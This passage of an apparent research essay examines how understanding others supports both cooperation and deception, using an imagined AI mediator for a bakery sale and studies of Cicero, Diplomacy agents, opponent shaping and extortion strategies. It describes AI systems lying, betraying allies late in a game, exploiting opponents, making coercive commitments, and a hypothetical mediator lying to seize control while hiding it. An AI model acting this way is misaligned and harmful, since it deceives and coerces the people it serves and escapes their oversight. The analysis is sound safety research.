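If how people use their insight depends on motive and context, they should perform differently on the same task with a partner than with a rival. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* with another game of cups. In the competitive version, the player hid one sticker and kept it if the other person guessed the wrong cup. In the cooperative version, the player hid two stickers under one cup, and each person got one if the other person guessed wrong. The other person always chose the cup that the player pointed to, so the player could win both versions by pointing to the empty cup.

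Among 120 four-year-olds, the younger ones won more stickers when cooperating than when competing, while the older ones did equally well in both cases. Adults played online with a computer program that they believed was a person. In one experiment with 194 adults, cooperators won 71% of the stickers and competitors 51%, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations. In another, 174 adults played both versions and won 81% when cooperating and 66% when competing, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations. Tsoi and colleagues conclude that people use theory of mind more successfully when they cooperate.

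For adults, this conclusion is doubtful. A rival has good reason to distrust a player's pointing, so a competitor might sometimes point to the sticker as a double bluff. Against someone who can see through any pattern, the safest strategy is to point at random, which wins half the time. The competitors in the first experiment won 51% of the time. They also switched between the right and wrong cup more often than cooperators did, as people would if they were trying to be unpredictable. Because the program always followed the player's pointing, thinking one step further about the opponent made them win less often. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may explain the adults' results. It is less likely to explain the children's, because four-year-olds did not switch more when competing.

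The cooperative players also had to mislead someone, although that person benefited. In the first adult experiment, 27% of competitors used words like "deception" or "trick" to describe their strategy, compared with 11% of cooperators. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could be due to chance. People may be slower to recognize a lie when everyone gains from it. A mediator who is sure that a sale at $230,000 would be good for both Ruth and Omar could make the same mistake.

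Negotiation mixes the two games, since the parties both create value and divide it. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), Adam Galinsky and colleagues separated perspective-taking, thinking about what someone else is thinking, from empathy, feeling what they feel. In one exercise, the seller of a business had a lowest price above the buyer's highest, so the two could agree only if they discovered that their other interests were compatible. For example, the buyer could offer the seller a job. Perspective-taking helped negotiators find such hidden deals. In a negotiation over several issues, it also helped them increase the total value and claim a larger share of it. Empathy helped less and sometimes got in the way. This means a mediator who can use perspective-taking to find an agreement can also use it to identify who can be pushed to concede more.

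In *From Glue to Gasoline* (2013), Jason Pierce and colleagues found that when people felt they were competing, taking the other side's perspective made them more willing to use underhand negotiating tactics, deceive their counterpart and cheat on a word puzzle. It did not have this effect in cooperative settings. They argue that people who imagine a competitor's thoughts imagine the competitor planning to cheat, and so cheat first. On this account, perspective-taking can not only help people act on a motive they already have but also give them a new one, by making a rival look more threatening.

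### Why cooperative primates may deceive more

The experiments with people leave open why helpfulness and deceit should draw on the same ability at all. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, offer an evolutionary explanation. In their model, animals meet in pairs and can help each other. Helping costs the helper 0.5 and gives the partner 1.5. There are three strategies:

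- *Conditional cooperators* help partners who help. They make mistakes, and so help a known cheat in 20% of meetings.
- *Honest defectors* never help and do nothing to hide it.
- *Tactical deceivers* never help but conceal it, for example by cheating only when nobody is watching. Concealment has a cost, say 0.1.

If a deceiver's concealment works 80% of the time, cooperators help it in 84% of meetings. They are fooled in 80% of meetings and help by mistake in a fifth of the rest. If almost everyone in the population is a conditional cooperator, the average earnings per meeting are as follows.

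| Strategy | Calculation | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Honest defector | 0.20 × 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Deceiver, concealment works 80% of the time | 0.84 × 1.5 − 0.1 | 1.16 |
| Deceiver, concealment works 50% of the time | 0.60 × 1.5 − 0.1 | 0.80 |

Cooperators can keep out open cheats, but a good enough deceiver does better than the cooperators and spreads. Once deceivers have spread so far that nobody helps, concealment takes effort but gains nothing, so open cheats replace the deceivers.

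Deceivers can last only if deception gets harder as it becomes more common, which is plausible if cooperators learn to watch for it. McNally and Jackson consider the simple case in which concealment always works when deceivers are very rare and never works when everyone is a deceiver. With the costs and benefits used here, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Everyone then earns 0.35 per meeting, about a third of what they would earn if nobody deceived.

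The model predicts that species with more ways of cooperating should deceive more, because each form of cooperation is another thing to exploit. McNally and Jackson tested this in 24 primate species, from prosimians to apes. They scored each species from 0 to 3 on whether its members form coalitions, share food and look after each other's young. They measured deception by counting the incidents primatologists had reported. They allowed for how closely related the species were, how much each had been studied, and the relative size of the neocortex, a part of the brain that earlier work had linked to deception.

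More cooperative species were reported to deceive more. Among free-ranging animals, each additional form of cooperation went with about 2.6 times as many reports of deception (0.96 on a logarithmic scale, standard error 0.34). When captive animals were included, it went with about twice as many (0.72, standard error 0.23). Neocortex size made no significant difference once the analysis included cooperation.

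The deception data are almost all anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson call their analysis initial support rather than an authoritative test. Species with busier social lives may give observers more incidents to interpret as deceit. An animal can also deceive without any idea of what others believe, if it has learned that stealing works better behind a rock. So even if the pattern is real, it shows that cooperation makes deception more beneficial, but does not establish whether both depend on the same mental ability.

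### Whether any of this applies to AI

The studies of children and negotiators fit the view that people have one ability to understand others, or a closely related set of abilities, and that how they use it depends largely on context and motive. The candy experiment is the best evidence for the third of the four meanings of "the same skill", that training one use improves the other. But Ding and colleagues trained theory of mind itself, and none of these studies trained children to settle disputes honestly and then tested whether they had become better liars.

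Carrying the result over to AI is risky because the children already wanted the candy before the lessons and lacked only a way to get it, so a new skill led directly to new behaviour. Ackerman found that today's language models can already lie when a game rewards it. What they are inclined to do depends on their training, so giving them more insight into people need not make them lie more often, although it may make their lies harder to detect. Human abilities also develop together in ways that a model's may not. A child who can persuade people usually understands them fairly well, whereas o3 persuaded people while hardly asking what they thought.

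People also have restraints that a model may lack. Most children who understand their classmates also care about them to some extent, and the bullying studies suggest that caring matters more than skill in whether a child bullies. A developer can train a model to act as if it cares, but evidence about human empathy doesn't show how reliably the model will keep doing so when it could gain by cheating.

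The primate model may transfer better to AI, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about brains or feelings. It requires only a process that favours better-rewarded behaviour, and judges who reward apparent cooperation but can be fooled. Training a mediator on its users' ratings would meet both conditions. Ruth's five-star rating for a sale at $205,000 would reinforce the manipulation that produced it. In the model, the deceiver lost its advantage when its concealment worked half the time instead of four times in five, so developers may not have to catch every lie to make honesty the better strategy. Unlike a troop of monkeys, they can also penalise a detected lie far more heavily than an honest failure.

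## Planning around how others will respond

A mediator trained on its users' ratings can come to deceive them through trial and error. A mediator that plans could do so in its first dispute, by working out in advance that a lie would serve its goal. Planning around other people takes five steps:

1. List the available actions, such as proposals to make or facts to mention.
2. Predict how each party would respond to each action, given what they believe and want.
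3. Score the outcomes that could follow.
4. Choose the action with the highest average score.
5. See what the parties actually do, correct the estimates and start again.

The planner chooses the action a that maximises E[u(a, r(a))], where r(a) is the parties' response to a and u is the score of the result. E is the average over possible responses, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose the bakery's mediator considers suggesting a sale at $230,000, with Ruth's promise not to compete. It expects Ruth to accept, and it is 80% sure that Omar trusts her promise. Omar has a 90% chance of accepting if he trusts it and a 40% chance if he doesn't, so the chance of a sale is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. There is a 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% chance that Omar trusts the promise but refuses, and a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance that he distrusts it and refuses. If he refuses, the mediator's confidence that he trusts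 the promise should therefore fall from 80% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 40%. It should then probably try to make the promise more credible before changing the price.

### The same predictions with a different goal

The mediator could also offer to run the bakery itself for a year while Ruth and Omar negotiate, a delay that would cost them $40,000 of the $60,000 they stand to gain. Or it could make the same offer after falsely telling each of them that the other is about to sue.

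| Action | Chance that both agree | Joint gain if they agree | Average joint gain | Average months in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest the sale | 80% | $60,000 | $48,000 | 0 |
| Offer to run the bakery | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 | 3.6 |
| Lie, then offer to run the bakery | 70% | $20,000 | $14,000 | 8.4 |

A mediator can use the same predictions about Ruth and Omar to suggest the sale, if it scores outcomes by joint gain, or to tell the lie, if it scores them by its own control of the bakery.

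Scoring by joint gain doesn't guarantee honesty either. If a reassuring lie would raise the chance of a sale from 80% to 95%, the average joint gain would rise to $57,000, and the mediator would tell the lie unless something else ruled it out.

Researchers at DeepMind ran a similar comparison in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. Before each move the players negotiate in private, and then they all reveal their orders at once. They need allies to make progress, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise, and only one player can capture the 18 centres needed to win. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, built agents that offered each other formal contracts instead of talking. Every agent used the same two neural networks, one to predict moves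 and one to estimate each player's chance of winning. The agents differed in what they did with the predictions:

- *Negotiators* simulated the next turn with and without a deal, looked for deals that helped both sides, and kept them. To choose a deal they used the Nash bargaining solution, which favours the largest product of the two sides' gains. In the bakery this gives $230,000, because 30 × 30 is more than, say, 10 × 50.
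- *Deviators* made deals too, but the more sophisticated ones then assumed that their partner would comply and chose whatever move most improved their own chance of winning.
- *Sanctioning agents* behaved like negotiators until someone broke a deal with them. After that they maximised their own chance of winning minus the deal-breaker's.

Negotiators won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate, and the more sophisticated deviators won two to three times as often as negotiators. Only the sanctioning agents had a new goal. Negotiators also try to win, but they consider only moves that honor their agreements. So a planner can start breaking agreements because its goal changes or because it loses a constraint.

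A prompt can give a language model a goal, even though the model has no separate part that holds one. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models bargain over $10 in 2,700 games. They told the models to be greedy, fair or selfless, and varied how the models reasoned, for example by having them first think through the other side's beliefs and desires. The models almost always chose strategies that fitted the assigned goal, though the greedy and selfless ones behaved less extremely than expected. The effects of the goal largely held up under a stricter analysis, but most effects of the reasoning method did not.

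### Plans that survive being disclosed

The table leaves out secrecy, which a planner with a harmful goal usually needs. If Ruth and Omar saw the mediator's reasoning about each option, they would probably still agree to the sale, because it would still be a good idea. The plan to frighten them into handing over the bakery would fail. A broker's plan can usually work even when everyone involved knows about it, because it gives them something they want. People would resist a plan to dominate them if they knew about it, so such a plan usually has to stay hidden.

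The planner also has to keep up the concealment. If there is a 2% chance each week that Ruth and Omar compare notes, the mediator has only a 35% chance of getting through the year undiscovered (0.98⁵²). Whenever one of them asks a question, the mediator needs an answer that fits all its earlier lies. Domination by deceit therefore requires everything in the planning loop plus skill at concealment, which brokering mostly doesn't need.

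An agent can hide a planned betrayal by staying honest until the last moment. When most players were sanctioning agents, ordinary deviators won less often than the agents they cheated. Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deviator to keep every deal until a betrayal would gain enough and the other players had become too weak to retaliate. In games where it betrayed its partners, it waited on average until about turn 82 of 101 with one type of contract and turn 93 of 110 with the other, and it won just over half of those games. Overall, it kept at least 99.7% of its deals and won only 1–2% more often than the sanctioning agents.

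The threat of punishment had made a cheating agent almost entirely honest, but a tester who counted broken promises only in the first half of those games would probably have found none. Punishing deal-breakers also puts the punisher at a disadvantage, and Kramár and colleagues found that agents that keep learning might gradually stop doing it.

The difference between brokers and dominators has exceptions in both directions. An honest broker must often keep confidences. If Ruth knew that Omar's limit was $260,000, she would hold out for more. The mediator can still tell both of them that it knows their limits, won't reveal them and is looking for a price in between, because the plan works even if they know about it. But revealing every detail of the plan can cause trouble. If Ruth knows that the mediator will split the difference, she has a reason to overstate her lowest price. The mediator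 may also need to keep the sale secret from outsiders, such as a landlord who might raise the rent before Omar could sign. Secrecy alone is therefore poor evidence that a mediator is acting dishonestly.

Some plans to dominate don't need secrecy. A threat works only if its target knows about it, and a strong enough planner can announce its plans to people who can't stop it. In *Age of LLM* (2026), fifteen language models played 54 matches of a two-player war game. They sent each other many diplomatic messages but almost never trusted them, and ultimatums were the only kind of diplomacy that led to victory.

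### Whether Cicero deceived its allies

Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, was the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy, including its conversations, at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 online games without telling its 82 opponents that they were playing a machine, as they report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

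Cicero used the planning loop. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and its conversations with them, then chose the action a with the highest value of

u(a, predicted moves of the others) + λ log τ(a).

Here u is Cicero's own expected result, and τ(a) is the probability that a human would play action a after the same conversation. The weight λ was 0.003, so Cicero mostly pursued its own advantage and only slightly favoured the actions its messages would lead people to expect.

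To keep Cicero honest, its designers gave the language model Cicero's intended moves and trained it to write messages that matched them. But an honest message to a player whom Cicero was about to attack would reveal the attack, so the designers added a filter that discarded messages likely to make Cicero's plan less successful. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, describes the result in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). When Cicero was about to betray someone, the filter rejected every honest message, so Cicero stopped writing to that player. In the next round it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time, an excuse common in the human games it had learned from. Players often believed the excuse if Cicero used it on them only once.

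Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful". After reading its transcripts, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Another time, after a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues count any systematic pattern of causing false beliefs as deception if it serves some end other than the truth, so they don't need to show that Cicero had intentions.

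Much of the disagreement comes from how little the honesty safeguard covered. Cicero's planner chose its intended moves for the current turn only. A model that imitated human players filled in the later turns, and the planner didn't account for how a message would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A false promise about the future could therefore have come from imitating people who make such promises. England was misled either way, but this casts some doubt on Park and colleagues' description of the North Sea episode as premeditated.

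In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero in 24 more games, this time with people who knew that a bot was playing. Cicero won 20.

| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged by software as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient suspected of being lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

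The first row is weak evidence of honesty. Only about half the commitments the software flagged as broken had been broken, and the software couldn't detect fake alliances, so it would have missed much of what Park and colleagues found. The players' suspicions were no more reliable. Human players admitted telling each other 45 lies, and the recipients caught five.

Cicero's messages seem to have contributed little to its success. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which could be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero won mainly by predicting moves and planning well. A related Meta system, Diplodocus, played a version of the game without messages and could still mislead people. Zijlstra recalls that it made several pointless moves in support of his units, which he took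 as an offer of friendship, and then attacked when he left himself a little exposed.

### Language models in the full game

Cicero needed special training on human games. Ordinary language models initially struggled with Diplomacy, and in *SPIN-Bench* (2025) only three of the models tested could win even a simplified single-player version. A few months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way of describing the board that let even fairly small models play the full game. Each ranked model played France 20 times against six copies of the same small model, earning points for surviving, holding supply centres and winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points.

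The researchers also counted broken promises, for four models and eight games each:

| Model | Game score | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 35.4 or 31.6, depending on the version | about 44% |
| Mistral Small | 31.1 | about 46% |

(The last two percentages are worked out from the rates for separate kinds of promise.)

Breaking promises doesn't appear to decide who wins these games. Kimi-K2 and Gemini scored almost the same, although one broke far more promises than the other. The top scorer, o3, stayed on unusually good terms with the other players even as its army grew, but the study doesn't report how often it kept its promises.

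Many of the broken promises were probably not lies. GPT-4o counted them and treated a simple failure to act as a broken promise, and 6–14% of the models' orders were invalid. The models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack, which require a correct order, but only 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral, which they could often keep by doing nothing. These rates also can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

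In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues put a model in charge of Turkey, with every other player as its enemy, and told it how to win them over. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. But all the other players were copies of Mistral Small, so the result may be due more to that model's gullibility than to how persuasion works in general.

These models date from 2025, and the deception in the Turkey experiment followed instructions to deceive. *Four Bridges* (2026) cites later reports of models deceiving each other without being told to, in simple games with communication, long simulations and conversations where their interests conflict.

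### Steering how another agent learns

In Diplomacy, a player predicts what others will do next. A planner that deals with the same parties repeatedly can also predict what they will learn. Acting to steer how another agent learns is called *opponent shaping*.

The idea came from experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two simple AI agents that learn independently usually end up defecting forever. In 2018, researchers introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its move will change the other agent's next learning step. Dharna and colleagues recount that LOLA agents unexpectedly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and defecting only against a partner who defects. A successor called M-FOS learned to shape opponents without being told how those opponents learn, and it arrived at a form of extortion that theorists had described only a decade earlier.

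In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did the same with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy, an ordinary learner, adjusted its behaviour after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and adjusted only after 100 rounds, so its training rewarded it for what the first copy had learned in the meantime.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
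|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag Hunt (both gain most if both cooperate) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with the shaper earning most from mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated at first, then cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and finally exploited it almost completely. In the last row, the researchers changed only the shaper's rewards, and its opponent's earnings rose from 0.10 to 2.86. As in the bakery table, the shaper could exploit or help, and here a real language model learned to do one or the other depending on its rewards.

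The exploited player could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. If it had understood what the shaper was doing, it would have had good reason to stop cooperating, whereas a player in the Stag Hunt would have had no reason to resist. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test whether this understanding would change how players act, and their model was tiny and could communicate only through its moves. But shaping could matter for a mediator that handles thousands of claims for one insurer. Lawyers who deal with it repeatedly will learn from each settlement what is worth asking for, and the mediator could teach them to make reasonable demands or to accept too little.

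### Winning without an accurate model of the opponent

Under the planning loop, success seems to require good predictions of other people. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested this in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each of 50 rounds, the seeker wins a point by picking the hider's location and loses one otherwise. The models played against computer programs that form explicit beliefs about the other player, so the researchers could compare a model's predictions with the truth.

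Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of good moves improved its play. Against one sophisticated opponent, its average result as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match. A second version, which also had to state its reasoning, improved too. But Xie and colleagues found that this second version predicted its opponents' moves less accurately than if it had always answered 50%, with an average squared error of 0.131 instead of 0.052. Its reports of what the opponent believed were also worse than a constant guess.

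A model can win a hiding game with inaccurate predictions as long as it picks the likelier hiding place. If the hider goes left 60% of the time, a seeker that estimates the chance at 99% will search left, and so will one that estimates it at 60%. A model can also win points through simple habits, such as reacting to the opponent's last move, without modeling the opponent's beliefs.

Such shortcuts should help less in mediation. Choosing between $230,000 and $250,000 depends on how likely Omar is to accept each price, so it isn't enough to predict whether each probability is above or below 50%. This suggests that brokering a fair deal can require a better understanding of people than beating them at some games does, though evidence from one game with two moves isn't enough to establish how general the difference is.

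Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. When it had to work out its opponent's beliefs, it chose the best move in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers told it what the opponent believed, this rose to 96.3%. So GPT-5.4 was much better at using beliefs than at inferring them from behaviour. An AI would have to make such inferences if people didn't confide in it.

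## Promises, threats and punishment

Even a mediator that understood Ruth and Omar perfectly might fail to get them to agree, because once Omar has paid Ruth, she may have good reason to open a rival shop. She needs a way to bind herself to her promise not to compete.

Suppose Ruth promises Omar that she won't open a rival shop, which would earn her $30,000. She could deposit $50,000 with a lawyer, who must give it to Omar if she opens the shop. Breaking her promise would then cost her $20,000 overall, so Omar can believe her.

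Ruth could also use a deposit to back a threat. If she just tells Omar that she will refuse any price below $255,000, he has little reason to believe her, because selling for $230,000 would leave her $30,000 better off than not selling. But suppose the lawyer must give her $50,000 deposit to charity if she sells for less than $255,000. A sale at $230,000 would then leave her with $180,000, and she would rather keep her half of the bakery. Omar's best response is to pay $255,000.

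In both cases, the deposit makes it expensive for Ruth to go back on her word. Without a deposit, a one-off threat is as hard to believe as a one-off promise. Clifton (2020) explains the reason in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off and can no longer change the target's choice. People sometimes carry out such threats anyway. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing, and people typically reject unfair offers.

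### Why cooperation often needs punishment

Repeated dealings can make promises believable without legal enforcement. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Dafoe and colleagues point out that no amount of understanding or communication would help in a single round, because defecting always earns a player more.

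Now suppose the game may continue, and one player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Defecting gains the other player 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always above 50%, defecting lowers that player's expected total score. Against someone who never punishes, defecting would earn 5 points in every round.

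Contracts work on the same principle, since each party accepts in advance that a court will punish it for a breach. An AI agent that could never punish anyone would be safer in one respect but easy to exploit. A mediator is in a better position because it can leave punishment to the court or the lawyer holding the deposit.

### Extortion and generosity

The ability to punish also allows a player to demand more than a fair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that fix the relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. With an *extortionate* strategy, a player's surplus over 1, the score for mutual defection, is always a chosen multiple of the other player's surplus. To enforce a multiple of three, the extortioner needs to remember only the previous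 round:

- If both players cooperated, it cooperates with probability 11/13.
- If it cooperated and the other player defected, it cooperates with probability 1/2.
- If it defected and the other player cooperated, it cooperates with probability 7/26.
- If both defected, it defects.

Suppose the other player always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. In the long run c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. The extortioner earns 3 in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 in the other four, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The cooperator earns 3 in seven rounds and nothing in four, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91.

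The cooperator is being cheated but can't do better by changing its own play, since always defecting would bring its score down to 1. An opponent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score therefore tends to end up cooperating fully. But as the extortioner raises the multiple, the cooperator's score falls towards 1 and its reason to cooperate disappears, which limits how much the extortioner can demand.

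A player with theory of mind can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. Press and Dyson note that this turns the game into an ultimatum game, but that refusing won't work if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to the other player. The extortioner's power then comes from being impossible to influence, and it doesn't need to understand its victim.

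In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied *generous* strategies from the same family, which use the score for mutual cooperation (3) as their baseline instead of the score for mutual defection. With a multiple of three, the generous player falls short of 3 by three times as much as the other player does. Both earn 3 if the other player always cooperates, but if it always defects, it earns about 2.23 and the generous player earns 0.69.

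The two types earn the following when they meet each other and their own kind, with a multiple of three for both:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Generous player earns | 1.50 | 3.00 |

When an extortioner plays a generous player, the extortioner earns 2.50 and the generous player 1.50. But against either kind of opponent, a generous player earns half a point more than an extortioner does. If everyone in a large population plays everyone else and people copy whoever earns most, generosity spreads. With these payoffs, extortioners earn more than generous players only in groups of fewer than four, where most of their games are against someone they can exploit.

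Stewart and Plotkin found the same pattern in simulations. Populations of 100 that began with extortion evolved towards generosity, and extortioners were common only in very small populations. Players can also be too generous. When selection is weak, a generous strategy from this family can resist every rival only if its shortfall is less than twice its opponent's. The generous player in the table would therefore outcompete extortioners, but another strategy could replace it. Extortioners might do better if they recognised each other and cooperated among themselves, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage wouldn't last, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

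Both types punish defection, so a tester can't tell which type an AI agent is by seeing it punish people. The tester could find out by cooperating in every round and checking whether the agent does too.

### Commitment races

Omar could also hire a lawyer and make a deposit that he loses if he pays more than $205,000. Whoever commits first and tells the other gets $55,000 of the $60,000 they stand to gain between them, so both have a reason to hurry. If each commits before hearing about the other's deposit, no price is acceptable to both, and they lose the whole $60,000.

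This is a *commitment race*, in which each side rushes to bind itself before the other does. Clifton compares it to the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same time, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the pressure to be first leads agents to commit before they have thought enough. For example, two AI systems might each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. If their ideas of a fair demand differ slightly, each will later see the other as a bully, and they could end up in a war neither wanted. Kokotajlo expects AI to make such races worse, because a program can bind itself by changing its own code and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo describes these claims as weakly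 held and concedes that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today.

Making the parties more transparent to each other can help or hurt. Clifton notes that a country that closely monitors its rival will probably notice the rival starting to build a doomsday device. But transparency also makes dangerous commitments more useful, since throwing out a steering wheel is pointless if nobody can see it. Transparency probably helps most when the parties can see a commitment before it takes effect, for instance because the lawyer has to wait a week before accepting any deposit.

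Understanding the other side can be a disadvantage in a race to commit. If Ruth learns that Omar has committed to $205,000, her best response is to accept it. But if she commits without finding out, he can't use his deposit to push her down, though she risks losing the sale. Commitment is therefore a source of power separate from theory of mind, and a system that reads people poorly could still be dangerous because it can commit.

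### Whether gains in coercive skill cancel out

According to the chess argument, gains in coercive skill largely cancel when everyone makes them. Suppose Ruth and Omar divide their $60,000 in proportion to their skill at applying pressure. Each gets $30,000 if both have a skill of 1, and the same amount if both improve to 3. By contrast, Dafoe and colleagues expect gains in cooperative skill to add up. If both get better at finding good deals and the total rises to $80,000, each gets $40,000.

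If Ruth's skill rises to 3 while Omar's stays at 1, she gets $45,000 and he gets $15,000. Generosity succeeds in evolving populations, but that result is little reassurance in such cases because it assumes that everyone plays everyone else and can copy the winners. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that extortion does particularly well between two separate populations, and that it benefits the one that adapts more slowly. A company that runs the same negotiating software for a year, while its customers learn how to deal with it, would be the slower side. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners are also harder to discipline when they earn a bonus for finishing ahead of the other player.

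Equal skill doesn't solve the problem if threats destroy value. Suppose Ruth and Omar each have a 10% chance of managing to commit to an extreme price. Both do so 1% of the time, and the resulting deadlock costs them $600 on average. If both get better at it and the chance rises to 50%, their bargaining positions are still equal, but they deadlock 25% of the time and lose $15,000 on average.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. They reply that destructive abilities often cancel out through deterrence, and that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction because leaders who have them became more cautious. This record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding war until 2026 would have been about 46%.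 Deterrence also depends on each side knowing what the other has committed to, and commitment races go wrong because the sides lack that knowledge.

If one party is an AI far ahead of everyone else, the others' skills won't cancel out its advantage, and even very simple programs can extort people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a machine, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people saw little point in punishing a machine when that wouldn't change its strategy.

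*Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies that a target can use to bring an extortioner back to a fair division. But refusing to cooperate puts pressure on an extortioner only if it needs the cooperation. A far more capable AI might not need it, or might be able to make refusal much worse than the 1 point that each player gets in the Prisoner's Dilemma when both defect. People would then have to rely on the AI's goals, or on restraints put in place before it became so powerful.

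### Commitments that need everyone's consent

If the power to commit is dangerous, one response is to allow only some kinds of commitment. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether *multilateral* commitments, which take effect only if several parties agree, favour cooperation more than *unilateral* ones, which a single party can make alone. In the bakery they do, because Omar would gladly approve a deposit that backs Ruth's promise not to compete, but not one that backs her threat to hold out for $255,000. If the lawyer accepts only deposits that both of them approve, Ruth can still make her promise believable but not her threat. The race also ends, because neither can commit without the other's approval.

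A rule like this would also block some useful commitments. Someone who vows never to pay blackmailers can't expect the blackmailers to consent. Unilateral commitments can also solve the Prisoner's Dilemma if they are conditional. When one player commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating. Some American states have used conditional commitments to try to change how the country elects its president. Each promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have promised the same.

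Consent protects only the people whose consent is needed. Two bakeries can agree to raise their prices without their customers' consent. Consent also means little once one side has threatened the other, because a victim will sign almost anything to stop a threat. A rule about contracts is therefore of little use if the stronger party can make threats without a contract.

Someone also has to enforce the rule. Clifton observes that laws typically don't let people ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat, so human societies already restrict which commitments people can make. An AI system that can bind itself by editing its own code doesn't need a court's help to commit to a threat. Requiring consent is still a sensible default for coordination tools, since a mediator's clients mostly need a way to make promises to each other.

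### Safe Pareto improvements

Even when parties can make joint commitments, they may disagree about what would happen without one. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves. A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this problem by leaving every party no worse off than it would have been by default, whatever the default turns out to be.

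Making crashes less harmful isn't enough, because the drivers would then have less reason to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by changing all the payoffs according to the same rule. In one of their examples, each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5:

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
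| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares and the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

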